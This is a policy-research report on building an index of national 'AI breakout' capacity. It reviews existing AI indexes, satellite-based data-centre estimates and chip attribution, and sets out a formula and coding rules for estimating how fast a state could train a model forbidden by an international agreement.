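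Counting the chips is harder, though, because they differ in how well they run models, which depends heavily on memory and the speed of communication between chips as well as on operations per second. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An index based only on operations per second would have missed much of that growth.

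### Will compute remain a chokepoint?

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress". The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the leading developers have used better algorithms to get more from large clusters rather than to switch to small ones. Sastry and colleagues point out that better algorithms also depend partly on compute, because researchers with more of it can run more experiments. On this view, a state with few chips will stay behind.

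AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed limits on compute "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Beyond Training* extends the argument to rules that identify powerful models by how much compute they use when they run. That amount also falls as algorithms improve, so a rule based on today's figure would soon miss equally capable models.

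Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different goals. Staying at the frontier takes more compute every year, while reaching any fixed level of capability takes less. If governments mainly fear that a rival will pull ahead, large clusters should remain a good indicator. If they fear a particular capability, such as designing a biological weapon, the number of states that can reach it will grow even if nobody builds another cluster. An agreement to prevent dangerous AI would probably focus on particular capabilities, which favours the sceptics' view.

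The supply of chips is also growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. More chips and lower requirements both increase the number of places where someone could train a given model.

Barnett thinks governments can still slow this down. They could keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few countries, require new chips to report their location, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Location reporting looks the most practical for an index, because it would produce data directly. Research restrictions are much harder to verify, but Barnett expects compute-based controls to eventually become infeasible without them. The paper classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

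For the next few years, a count of accelerators is probably still the best single indicator of AI breakout capacity, provided that researchers regularly update their estimate of how many a violator would need. That estimate is likely to cause far more error than the count. Missing half of a state's chips would make the count wrong by a factor of two, while assuming that the compute needed for training falls 3-fold a year when it actually falls 60-fold would make the estimate wrong by a factor of 400 after two years.

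## What do existing AI indexes and datasets measure?

Existing AI data are either national scores, which combine talent, investment, research and policy into one number per country, or facility lists, which record individual clusters and data centres. None of the main AI indexes measures how quickly a state could build a particular AI system. The facility lists are much closer to what an index of AI breakout capacity needs, but the best of them covers only about half of the world's AI computing capacity and often cannot show who is using a site.

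### National scores

Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts AI indexes into those that measure development and adoption and those that measure governance and ethics. Speed is not a category. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, compared the size and purpose of the best-known ones. This table uses their figures, with newer ones where available:

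| Index | Countries | Indicators | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool | 36 | 23 | AI activity, development and impact |
| Tortoise Global AI Index | 83 | 122 | AI implementation, innovation and investment |
| Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index | About 190 | 69 | Governments' readiness to use AI in public services |
| IMF's AI Preparedness Index | 174 | 29 | Readiness to adopt AI |

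The Oxford Insights and IMF indexes are the least relevant to breakout, because a country can adopt AI successfully by buying it from abroad.

Tortoise Media published the fifth edition of its index in 2024. According to Security Informed, it combines measures of a country's total AI capacity with measures relative to its population and economy. Stanford's tool also offers a per-person ranking, which favours small countries such as Singapore. Relative measures are little use for estimating breakout capacity, because a model that takes 50,000 accelerators to train takes that many whatever the size of a country's population or economy.

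### How Stanford calculates its score

Stanford's tool is the easiest to examine because its data are public. The 2024 edition had 42 indicators in eight groups: research and development, responsible AI, the economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. The indicators included journal articles, private investment, AI laws passed, and the tone of social media posts about AI.

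*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and used fewer indicators. According to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, the 2025 edition has 23 indicators in seven pillars, with education, workforce and diversity merged into a single talent pillar. Stanford HAI announced in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that it would update the tool again by the end of 2026.

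The 2024 paper gives the method in full. Stanford first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

A pillar's score is the weighted average of its indicators, and a country's total is the weighted average of its pillars. In an invented example with two equally weighted pillars, one counts accelerators and the other counts AI laws:

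| State | Accelerators | Score | AI laws | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1,000,000 | 100 | 2 | 0 | 50 |
| G | 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 45 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 12 | 100 | 50 |

State H has no accelerators but ties with State F, which has a million. An average lets a high score in one area make up for a low score in another, which is reasonable for a summary of national AI activity. Averaging doesn't work for breakout capacity, because a state can't make up for a lack of chips by passing more laws.

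Four senior members of Stanford's team set the weights. Each rated the importance of every pillar and indicator, and Stanford used the median rating. The four members considered education and responsible AI important, but gave them lower weights because the data covered some countries much better than others.

Users can change the weights on the website, but putting all the weight on infrastructure would not rank countries by their AI clusters. In the 2024 edition, the infrastructure pillar consisted of semiconductor exports, internet speed, and the number and combined performance of a country's machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers. Owners submit their machines to the Top500 voluntarily, so a huge cluster that its owner doesn't submit adds nothing to its country's score.

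When a country has no figure for an indicator, Stanford uses the median of all the countries. A secretive country therefore gets a middling value, whereas in Jo and Gartzke's nuclear index a missing production figure could count as zero. The difference may be small for indicators such as private investment, where a few countries have nearly all of the total and the median is close to the bottom of the scale.

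### Are the ranks plausible?

In the 2025 edition, the United States came first with 78.60 points, followed by China (36.95), India (21.59), South Korea (17.24) and the United Kingdom (16.64), according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*.

The first two places would probably be the same on any sensible measure of breakout capacity. India's rise from seventh to third in one year is harder to accept, because the time India would need to build a frontier model is very unlikely to have changed that much relative to other countries. AI Spectrum India notes that the new talent pillar suits India's strengths in AI skills and hiring. Those strengths would help in a breakout only if India could also get enough accelerators.

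Changes in method also change countries' ranks. The 2024 edition ranked the United Kingdom third and India fourth for 2023, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). Outlook Business gives their 2023 ranks as sixth and seventh, presumably because Stanford recalculated them with the new indicators. Each country seems to have dropped three places retroactively. A government using the ranking to judge its rivals would have had to revise its view even though nothing in those countries had changed.

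Further down, AIgazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete* ranks Spain above Japan and Canada. None of this is as odd as ranking Trinidad above North Korea. But small differences in score separate much of the top 20, so little can be inferred from their order.

The size of the gap between the leading two countries depends heavily on who is measuring it, and how. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state institute, publishes its own index of AI innovation, with 41 indicators for 46 countries. According to 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, a Chinese newspaper report, the 2026 edition gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49. The table compares China's score with the American one on both indexes and on two measures of computing performance from a list of AI supercomputers:

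| Measure | China as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|
| Chinese institute's index, 2026 edition | 77% |
| Stanford's index, 2025 edition | 47% |
| Recorded AI supercomputers, 16-bit performance, March 2025 | 20% |
| Recorded AI supercomputers, H100-equivalents, March 2025 | 13% |

Both indexes count things that China produces in large quantities, such as research papers and patents, and these bring its total closer to the American total. The Chinese institute acknowledges that China still has less AI computing capacity than the United States.

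The last two rows cover the same machines. The *16-bit* figure counts arithmetic on numbers stored in 16 binary digits. An *H100-equivalent* is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, and this measure also counts faster, less precise 8-bit arithmetic on chips that support it. More of the American machines presumably support it. Even if we count only chips, the choice of unit changes China's relative position by about a third.

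### A list of AI supercomputers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled the list of AI supercomputers in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* from public sources. They searched the web for announcements, added machines from existing lists such as the Top500, and looked up each machine's chips, owner, location and opening date. The list has 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and 225 older ones.

The United States had about 75 percent of the total recorded performance in March 2025, and China had about 15 percent. Companies' share had risen from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent.

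The list covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues believe they probably found government machines more easily than company ones, since governments publish more about their projects. In their data, China's share was about 40 percent in early 2022, double its 2019 share, but they cannot tell whether that rise was real or a result of thin data. They are more confident about the recent shares because they could check them against other sources.

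To qualify, a system when it opened needed at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. This rule is sensible for studying the frontier, but it sets a threshold that keeps rising. The performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, or nearly 100-fold in five years, so a cluster that would have led the world in 2020 would barely qualify if built in 2025. But the computing power needed to reach any fixed level of capability was falling, so a researcher interested in a particular forbidden capability would want the threshold to fall too.

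Pilz and colleagues also found that the largest company systems consistently had about ten times the performance needed for the largest training runs, not counting preliminary experiments. A state might therefore be able to train a leading model on a cluster far smaller than the world's largest, which is another reason to record medium-sized clusters.

Epoch AI hosts the list but has stopped developing it. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* explains that the public version omits the names of Chinese systems and rounds their specifications to one significant figure to protect the sources. A cluster of 14,900 chips would appear as 10,000, and one of 15,100 as 20,000. These rounding errors may largely cancel out in a national total, but outsiders cannot check any Chinese entry against its sources. By contrast, Fuhrmann and Tkach's coding sheets for nuclear plants listed the sources for each fact.

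### Finding data centres from satellite images

Epoch AI now focuses on a database of large data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the database started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44 percent of world capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

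Epoch AI's *Data centers* currently lists 99 sites, which together have enough power for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and has the performance of about 1.5 million H100 chips.

Researchers find AI data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They can tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse by its rows of cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substation. Construction and air quality permits can also show the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner's name.

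The analysts then work out the number of chips in steps, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out:

1. They count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove.
2. From the heat, they estimate the power that the computing equipment uses.
3. They divide that power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. If each chip draws 1,000 watts and the other equipment adds 74 percent, a site with 100 megawatts holds about 57,000 chips.
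4. They multiply the number of chips by the performance of each one. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying at the time.

Epoch AI's analysts saw seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google site in Omaha and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the roughly 212 megawatts implied by the water flow listed in a permit. But they initially put a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for its size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

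The records include dated observations, which the Nuclear Latency dataset lacks. In Globaia's (2026) copy of the database, the entry for an Alibaba site at Zhangbei, in northern China, describes images from December 2025. Some of the cooling fans had snow in them, which suggested that only the others were running, since warm air would have melted the snow. Entries like this let a researcher reconstruct what a well-informed outsider could have seen at the time.

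### How much do the 99 sites cover?

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. It calculates this share by comparing the sites with separate estimates of the number of chips sold.

Most of the sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. Others are in countries including China, Malaysia, Norway and Australia. Epoch AI applies a lower size threshold outside the United States to make coverage more balanced, but permits are harder to find in many countries. It also mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, although their older chips could still be useful to a state short of new ones.

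Coverage of 46 percent is enough to show where the largest sites are, but it only weakly supports a national ranking. A country with 5 percent of the recorded capacity has at least 2.3 percent of the world total. If it also owned everything the database misses, its share would be 56 percent. The higher figure is implausible, but ruling it out requires evidence from outside the database.

Growing coverage can also be mistaken for growing capacity. The share covered has tripled since the launch, so comparing the first version's total with today's would greatly overstate how much the world has built. It is safer to calculate growth from the opening dates in the latest version, which also includes older capacity missing from the first.

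Two Chinese sites show how much the type of chip affects computing capacity. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has about 169 megawatts of power for computing equipment, and a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170. Alibaba's site has a capacity of about 32,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's at 81,000.

The difference arises because Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's site contains 213,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips, which were designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. Each counts as only 0.15 of an H100. But the H20 has fast memory, so its performance when running AI models is more than 0.15 of an H100's.

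### Who controls a data centre?

Both of Epoch AI's lists assign each site to the country where it stands. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the Oxford Internet Institute argue that control over AI computing has three levels: the territory where a data centre stands, the nationality of the company that operates it, and the nationality of the company that supplied its chips.

Three sites from the database give three different patterns:

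| Site | Estimated H100-equivalents | Territory | Company | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave Norway | 51,000 | Norway | American | American (Nvidia) |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 32,000 | China | Chinese | American (Nvidia) |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | China | Chinese | Chinese (Huawei) |

If AI capacity is counted by territory, Norway has more from its one site than China has at Zhangbei. Norway's government could seize the building, but CoreWeave might disable the system or refuse to help run it. The Chinese government would probably find it much easier to use Alibaba's Zhangbei site, because the operator is also subject to Chinese law.

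Territory and operator are the important levels in a breakout lasting a few weeks, but the supplier's nationality becomes important if it lasts for years. If the United States cut off supplies after a breakout, the Nvidia chips already at Zhangbei would normally keep working, but Alibaba would struggle to replace or add to them. Huawei's site would be less exposed to a cutoff.

Few countries do well on all three. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which summarises the Oxford research, reports that only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI models, and only 24 have chips suited to training advanced models. More than 95 percent of the world's AI accelerators use chips from American companies. The United States and China are the only countries with accelerators from domestic suppliers.

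The Oxford team looked at *cloud regions*, groups of connected data centres where customers can rent computing power. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has similarly measured the AI computing available in each country's public cloud. Cloud companies advertise their regions and the chips in them, so other researchers can easily check the results. But a region may have a few hundred accelerators or a hundred thousand, and the method leaves out private clusters such as Colossus 2. A yes-or-no code for having a cloud region would have the same problem as one for having an enrichment plant, which makes it hard to tell a laboratory from a factory.

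None of the three levels covers the customer, who may be in a fourth country. Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses a data centre or how much they use, because many rental agreements are secret. Its entry for the Norwegian site lists OpenAI as a user but labels this "speculative".

### Smuggled chips and military clusters

Estimates of worldwide sales include smuggled chips but may credit them to the wrong country. Smugglers apparently took $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia, for example. Epoch AI estimates that servers and network equipment cost $26 billion per gigawatt of a data centre's computing power. At that rate, $3 billion would equip about 115 megawatts.

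Based on the performance per megawatt of two other sites in the database, that would provide roughly 75,000 to 140,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the type of chip. The low end is close to the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, and the high end is well above it. The figure would be lower if smugglers charge more than the normal price, as they probably do, but higher if they moved the same amount again by other routes.

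Those chips could still appear in the database if they ended up in a large, visible building, but they would be much harder to find if their owners spread them over dozens of small sites. Epoch AI is more likely to miss data centres below 100 megawatts, and it acknowledges that these could add up to a significant amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot know how China uses its computing power or gets round export controls without rules that make sellers identify their customers.

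Some military clusters are public. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California, was the largest government-owned machine that Pilz and colleagues found, with 22 percent of the performance of the largest company system. A secret military cluster would have no press release and probably no public permit, and its builders could put it underground or inside an existing base. Satellite images might still show the cooling equipment, but only if an analyst knew where to look. The 46 percent coverage estimate does not measure how much of the rest is military.

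### What companies keep to themselves

Facility lists show what a developer could train, but not what it has trained. Industry now produces more than 90 percent of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI, and the developers of the most capable ones increasingly withhold details such as training data size and parameter count. National scores that count published models also omit models a company has used only internally, even though a government could seize their weights.

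Companies also know more than outsiders about how fast their methods are improving. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading American developer. METR had access to internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

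That reason may well be sound, but it leaves researchers with a problem. The evidence that would best show how quickly the requirements for a breakout are falling may also help someone carry one out, and better satellite images cannot solve this. An evaluator with inside access can publish a conclusion without the evidence, but other researchers then have to decide how far to trust a number they cannot reproduce.

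## How would an AI breakout index be defined, coded and calculated?

An AI breakout index could estimate how many months each state would need to produce a particular forbidden system. Nobody has published one, so the design below is a proposal, except for the rules and numbers credited to a named source. The worked examples are illustrative.

### Which event counts as breakout?

Many proposals for an AI agreement set a limit on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.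 MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists similar proposals, including one for a limit of 10^24 FLOP and one for 10^25.

MIRI explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that it would rather limit what models can do. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start, but they learn its capabilities only after training it, which may be too late.

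Using such a limit as the breakout event is a problem because a state could cross it long before it had anything dangerous. MIRI deliberately set its limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit, and MIRI does not consider even today's frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense. A state with 5,000 accelerators could perform 10^24 FLOP in about six days. An index built on that event would give every state with a modest data centre a breakout time of a week or less.

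Other proposals define the event by capability. *AI breakout time*, an online essay from September 2026, bases its approach on the 2015 Iran deal. It recommends keeping everyone at least two to three years away from AI that can fully automate AI research or help carry out a biological attack. This time is measured from the best model that the agreement permits or that anyone can download. The margin is wide because the estimate could easily be wrong, and the author wants at least one year to remain if it is.

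Estimates of breakout time depend heavily on which event counts as breakout. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for such a project's hardware, before allowing for detection. Under the assumptions of the worked example below, that many chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two days. Both times could be right, because completing a training run of that size is a different event from gaining a decisive advantage.

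In the index, *AI breakout* could mean that a state has completed a system that an agreement forbids. Each estimate would define the forbidden system by its scores on a fixed set of tests and give the compute needed to reach those scores with current methods. That figure should include post-training, although *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that experts disagree about whether legal thresholds should include it. Researchers could separately record a breach of a lower legal limit as a warning sign.

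This definition is narrower than the one in the MIRI draft, where Scher and colleagues use "breakout" for an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Whether an attempt meets that description depends partly on how fast other governments react, so an index based on it would mix the violator's capacity with everyone else's.

A state could also break out openly or in secret. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats the collapse of an agreement and a covert project as separate risks, and rates collapse as the bigger one. After a collapse, a state could use every chip within its reach, while a covert project would have only the chips that inspectors do not monitor. The one-year figure in the Iran deal covered only declared plants, so an AI index should publish separate open and covert breakout times for each state.

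### One row for each facility

Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more nearby buildings (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometres apart) that share a hardware owner or facility operator and run specialised AI hardware. This is a sensible unit for the index because researchers can find a site, date it and check it again later.

Data on data centres is not enough by itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead, because a developer could combine many separate clusters of 5,000 chips. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips, but each would draw only about 6 megawatts, far below the 100 megawatts at which Epoch AI's coverage becomes more reliable.

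The index could therefore have one row per facility, a linked table listing the batches of chips in each facility, and one extra row per state for chips that researchers think exist but cannot locate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) suggests how large those extra rows might be. Researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million chips, or about 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. That is more than three times the share that the AI Futures Project expects to remain hidden under its plan.

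A cluster could get its own facility row if it has at least 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cut-off Epoch AI uses for recent GPU clusters. Smaller clusters would go into the state's extra row. The MIRI draft covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but researchers without inspectors would be unlikely to find clusters that small.

| Variable | What to enter | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
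| Accelerators | Number of each type, and how they connect | Scher and colleagues |
| Power | Reported and calculated megawatts, in separate columns | Epoch AI |
| Dates | Earliest plausible opening, first confirmed opening, expansions and closure | Partly Epoch AI |
| Host | The state where the site stands | Epoch AI |
| Owner and operator | Each company and its home state | Partly Epoch AI |
| Users | Known customers and their share of the site | Partly Epoch AI |
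| Chip supplier | The company and its home state | Partly Epoch AI |
| Declared use | Training, running models, both, or nothing declared | Proposed |
| Inspection status | None, layout checked, chips counted, or continuous monitoring, with the date | Proposed |
| Training record | The largest run the site has completed | Proposed |
| Confidence | The probability that the site exists as described, with sources | Proposed |

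Governments that signed an agreement could supply much of this themselves. The MIRI draft gives each party 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, including serial numbers where available, and requires an update at least every 90 days. It also counts broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. The index should copy that rule, since a state could otherwise shrink its apparent capacity by declaring chips broken and repairing them later.

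The inspection codes draw on nuclear practice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses applying the IAEA's checks on facility designs to data centres, to make sure there are no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. A layout check and a chip count rule out different kinds of cheating, so a single code for "inspected" would not show which had been done. The codes also need the date of the inspection, because a precise figure can quickly become a guess once inspectors lose access, as happened with Iran's uranium stock.

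Epoch AI dates a GPU cluster's opening to the first date on which it can confirm that at least 80 percent of the chips could run a job, which is often a few months after the real opening. This rule is cautious for a history of computing, but in a breakout index it would make states look slower than they are, so the table has a second column for the earliest plausible date.

When an upgrade substantially changes a cluster, Epoch AI also creates a new record and links it to the old one. Giving each site a permanent identifier and adding dated batches of chips to its record would be simpler. It would also avoid double entries like the one for Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu.

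Researchers should keep all conflicting estimates, not only the one they prefer. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources that put each building's total power between 139 and 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. If one source later proved wrong, researchers would need all six estimates to recalculate the figure.

### Which state gets credit for a cluster?

The MIRI draft makes each government responsible for clusters within its jurisdiction. That works for assigning legal duties, but Pilz and colleagues point out that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warned in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) that cloud services could let China use advanced computing located abroad. A count by territory alone would also make Malaysia look like a leading AI power, because it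 hosts DayOne Nusajaya, which Epoch AI has ranked among the five largest AI data centres by power.

The index could use these rules:

- **Clusters at home.** In an open breakout, the host state gets credit for every chip on its territory. Chips that a foreign company operates count only in the high estimate, because the operator might not cooperate.
- **Clusters abroad.** A company's home state gets no credit for them in an open breakout, since the host would probably cut them off. In a secret one, they count in the high estimate.
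- **Rented capacity.** The customer's state gets credit only in a secret breakout, and only in the high estimate, because the provider could stop the run once it noticed.
- **Private companies.** In an open breakout, domestic companies' clusters count in full after a delay for the government to take control.

Governments have legal means to take over private clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could centralise chips through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. They discuss this as a way to comply with a treaty, but a government could also use the power to break one. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* treats pooling private companies' computing power as one of three defining features of such a project.

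An invented state, J, has 130,000 chips that it could conceivably use:

| J's chips | Number | Secret breakout | Open breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored government cluster | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Domestic companies' clusters at home | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Foreign company's cluster in J | 30,000 | 0 | 0–30,000 |
| Domestic company's cluster abroad | 20,000 | 0–20,000 | 0 |
| Rented chips abroad | 10,000 | 0–10,000 | 0 |
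| **Total** | **130,000** | **10,000–40,000** | **70,000–100,000** |

J's 30,000 foreign-operated chips may also appear in the total for a secret breakout by the operator's home state. Both entries are legitimate, because either state might use the chips, but adding up every state's high estimate would count them twice. World totals should therefore use only the host column.

### The training-time formula

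The core calculation is:

training time = required compute / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves during training. It is well below 100 percent because chips wait for data and for one another, and some fail.

Suppose the forbidden model takes 10^26 FLOP to train, each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and utilisation is 40 percent. A state with 100,000 chips performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so it needs 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A state with 5,000 chips needs 50 million seconds, or about 19 months. State J would need 29 to 41 days in an open breakout and 72 to 289 days in a secret one.

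The formula reproduces MIRI's published calculation that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. It gives 731 days at 100 percent utilisation, with each H100 performing 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit format that the draft treaty uses. At a more realistic 40 percent utilisation, the same run would take five years.

MIRI's figure is still reasonable, because developers increasingly train in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast. At 50 percent utilisation, that brings the time back to two years. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed in its definition of an H100-equivalent. The two definitions can assign different H100-equivalent values to other chips, and they give different speeds for the formula, so every entry should include the number format. Switching the worked example to 8-bit, with utilisation unchanged, would cut the time from 29 days to about 15.

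When a state has several types of chip, researchers should calculate the operations per second for each type and add them up, because chips differ in speed. For example, Alibaba's Zhangbei site has an estimated 213,000 H20 chips, which would finish the example run in 14 days if each were as fast as an H100. An H20 has only 15 percent of an H100's speed, so the run would take about three months.

The formula suits a state that knows how to train the model and only has to carry out the run. Extra chips speed up research less than they speed up a known run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. On that assumption, a state with 20 times as many chips would finish a known run 20 times as fast but make new discoveries only about 4.5 times as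 fast.

### When less compute is enough

The 19-month estimate for 5,000 chips depends on the methods available when the run starts. It would shrink if required compute fell threefold in a year, roughly the rate that MIRI cites. A state that starts from an open-weight model may also need only part of the full run. How much is very uncertain, so the table shows two possibilities:

| Case | Required compute | 100,000 chips | 5,000 chips |
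|---|---|---|---|
| Full training with today's methods | 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 19 months |
| Full training after a threefold fall | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 days | 6.3 months |
| Open-weight start, 10% of the work left | 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days | 58 days |
| Open-weight start, 1% of the work left | 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 5.8 days |

The figure in the last row is close to the cost of fine-tuning and applies only if the downloaded model is already near the forbidden capability. Researchers should base the remaining share on how far the best open-weight model falls short of the forbidden test scores, and update it whenever a better model appears.

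If requirements keep falling threefold a year, the state with 5,000 chips could finish sooner by waiting. A run that starts today would finish in month 19, while one that starts in six months would take 11 months and finish in month 17. If requirements fell tenfold a year, waiting seven months would bring the finish forward to month 12. The index should therefore report the earliest possible finishing date, whether or not the run starts at once.

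Waiting also lets a state collect more chips. But it would gain much less from waiting if the agreement stopped research on better training methods, as the MIRI draft is meant to do. The index should use a slower rate of decline if there is good evidence that such a ban is working.

### Time before the training starts

A government that decides to break out may first have to seize data centres, connect them, gather training data and find people who can run the project. Some of these steps can happen at the same time, so researchers should add up only the durations of the steps on the critical path, as in Harney and colleagues' schedule for a nuclear weapon.

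There is little direct evidence on how long the preparations would take. Epoch AI assumes about three months between the sale of a chip and its use in a data centre, which is a reasonable guide for chips in storage. The MIRI draft estimates 120 days for locating and consolidating clusters, but it describes its numbers as guesses, and a government in a hurry might leave most chips where they are.

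If preparation takes one to four months, the state with 100,000 chips needs about two to five months in total, and the state with 5,000 needs 20 to 23. Training takes 20 times as long in the state with fewer chips, but if both states need four months of preparation, its total time is less than five times as long. Preparation matters most for the states with the most chips, so better data on it would improve the estimates for those states more than another satellite image would.

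Staff are the hardest part to code, because taking over a building does not oblige its engineers to stay or work well. The training record in the table of variables is a rough proxy, since a site that has already completed a large run probably has working software and an experienced team. Such a site could get a preparation time of less than a month if its staff seem likely to cooperate. A group of sites that have never trained a model together should get several months.

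### Reporting ranges

Each input should have a range, so that a computer can repeat the calculation thousands of times with values drawn at random from those ranges. Facilities that may not exist should be handled the same way. If a suspected site with 50,000 chips has a 40 percent chance of being real, it should appear with all its chips in 40 percent of the draws. Entering the average of 20,000 chips in every draw would be wrong, because the site has either 50,000 chips or none.

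A simpler calculation shows which errors matter most. Suppose the number of chips is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time, which is Epoch AI's margin for a site's power. Suppose the equivalent factors are 1.3 for utilisation and 3 for required compute. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is:

exp(√((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 3)²)) ≈ 3.25

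The 19-month estimate then becomes a range of about 6 to 62 months, and the 29-day estimate becomes 9 to 94 days. A perfect count of the chips would reduce the uncertainty factor only to about 3.1, because most of the uncertainty is about how much compute is required.

Comparisons between states are more precise than the times themselves. If researchers overestimate required compute by a factor of three, they do so for both states, and the error cancels out of the ratio. With the same margins for chips and utilisation, the state with 5,000 chips would take between 11 and 37 times as long to train the model as the state with 100,000. The index should include such ratios alongside the times. The ratios hold only if both states have the same methods and starting model, so a state with its own secret model would need a separate estimate.

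### Keeping old versions

The data file described in Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* is updated daily and has a changelog. This helps readers who want the latest figures, but a breakout index should also have a frozen release every three months, about as often as the MIRI draft would require governments to update their registers.

The index should record both when each fact became true and when researchers learned it. Suppose a cluster opens in March 2027 and researchers find it in November. The June 2027 version should still omit the cluster, while a corrected history should include it from March. Someone studying how governments reacted in June would start from the original version, and someone estimating what the state could do would use the corrected one. The Nuclear Latency dataset offers only a corrected history, which is why its secret plants cause problems in studies of deterrence.

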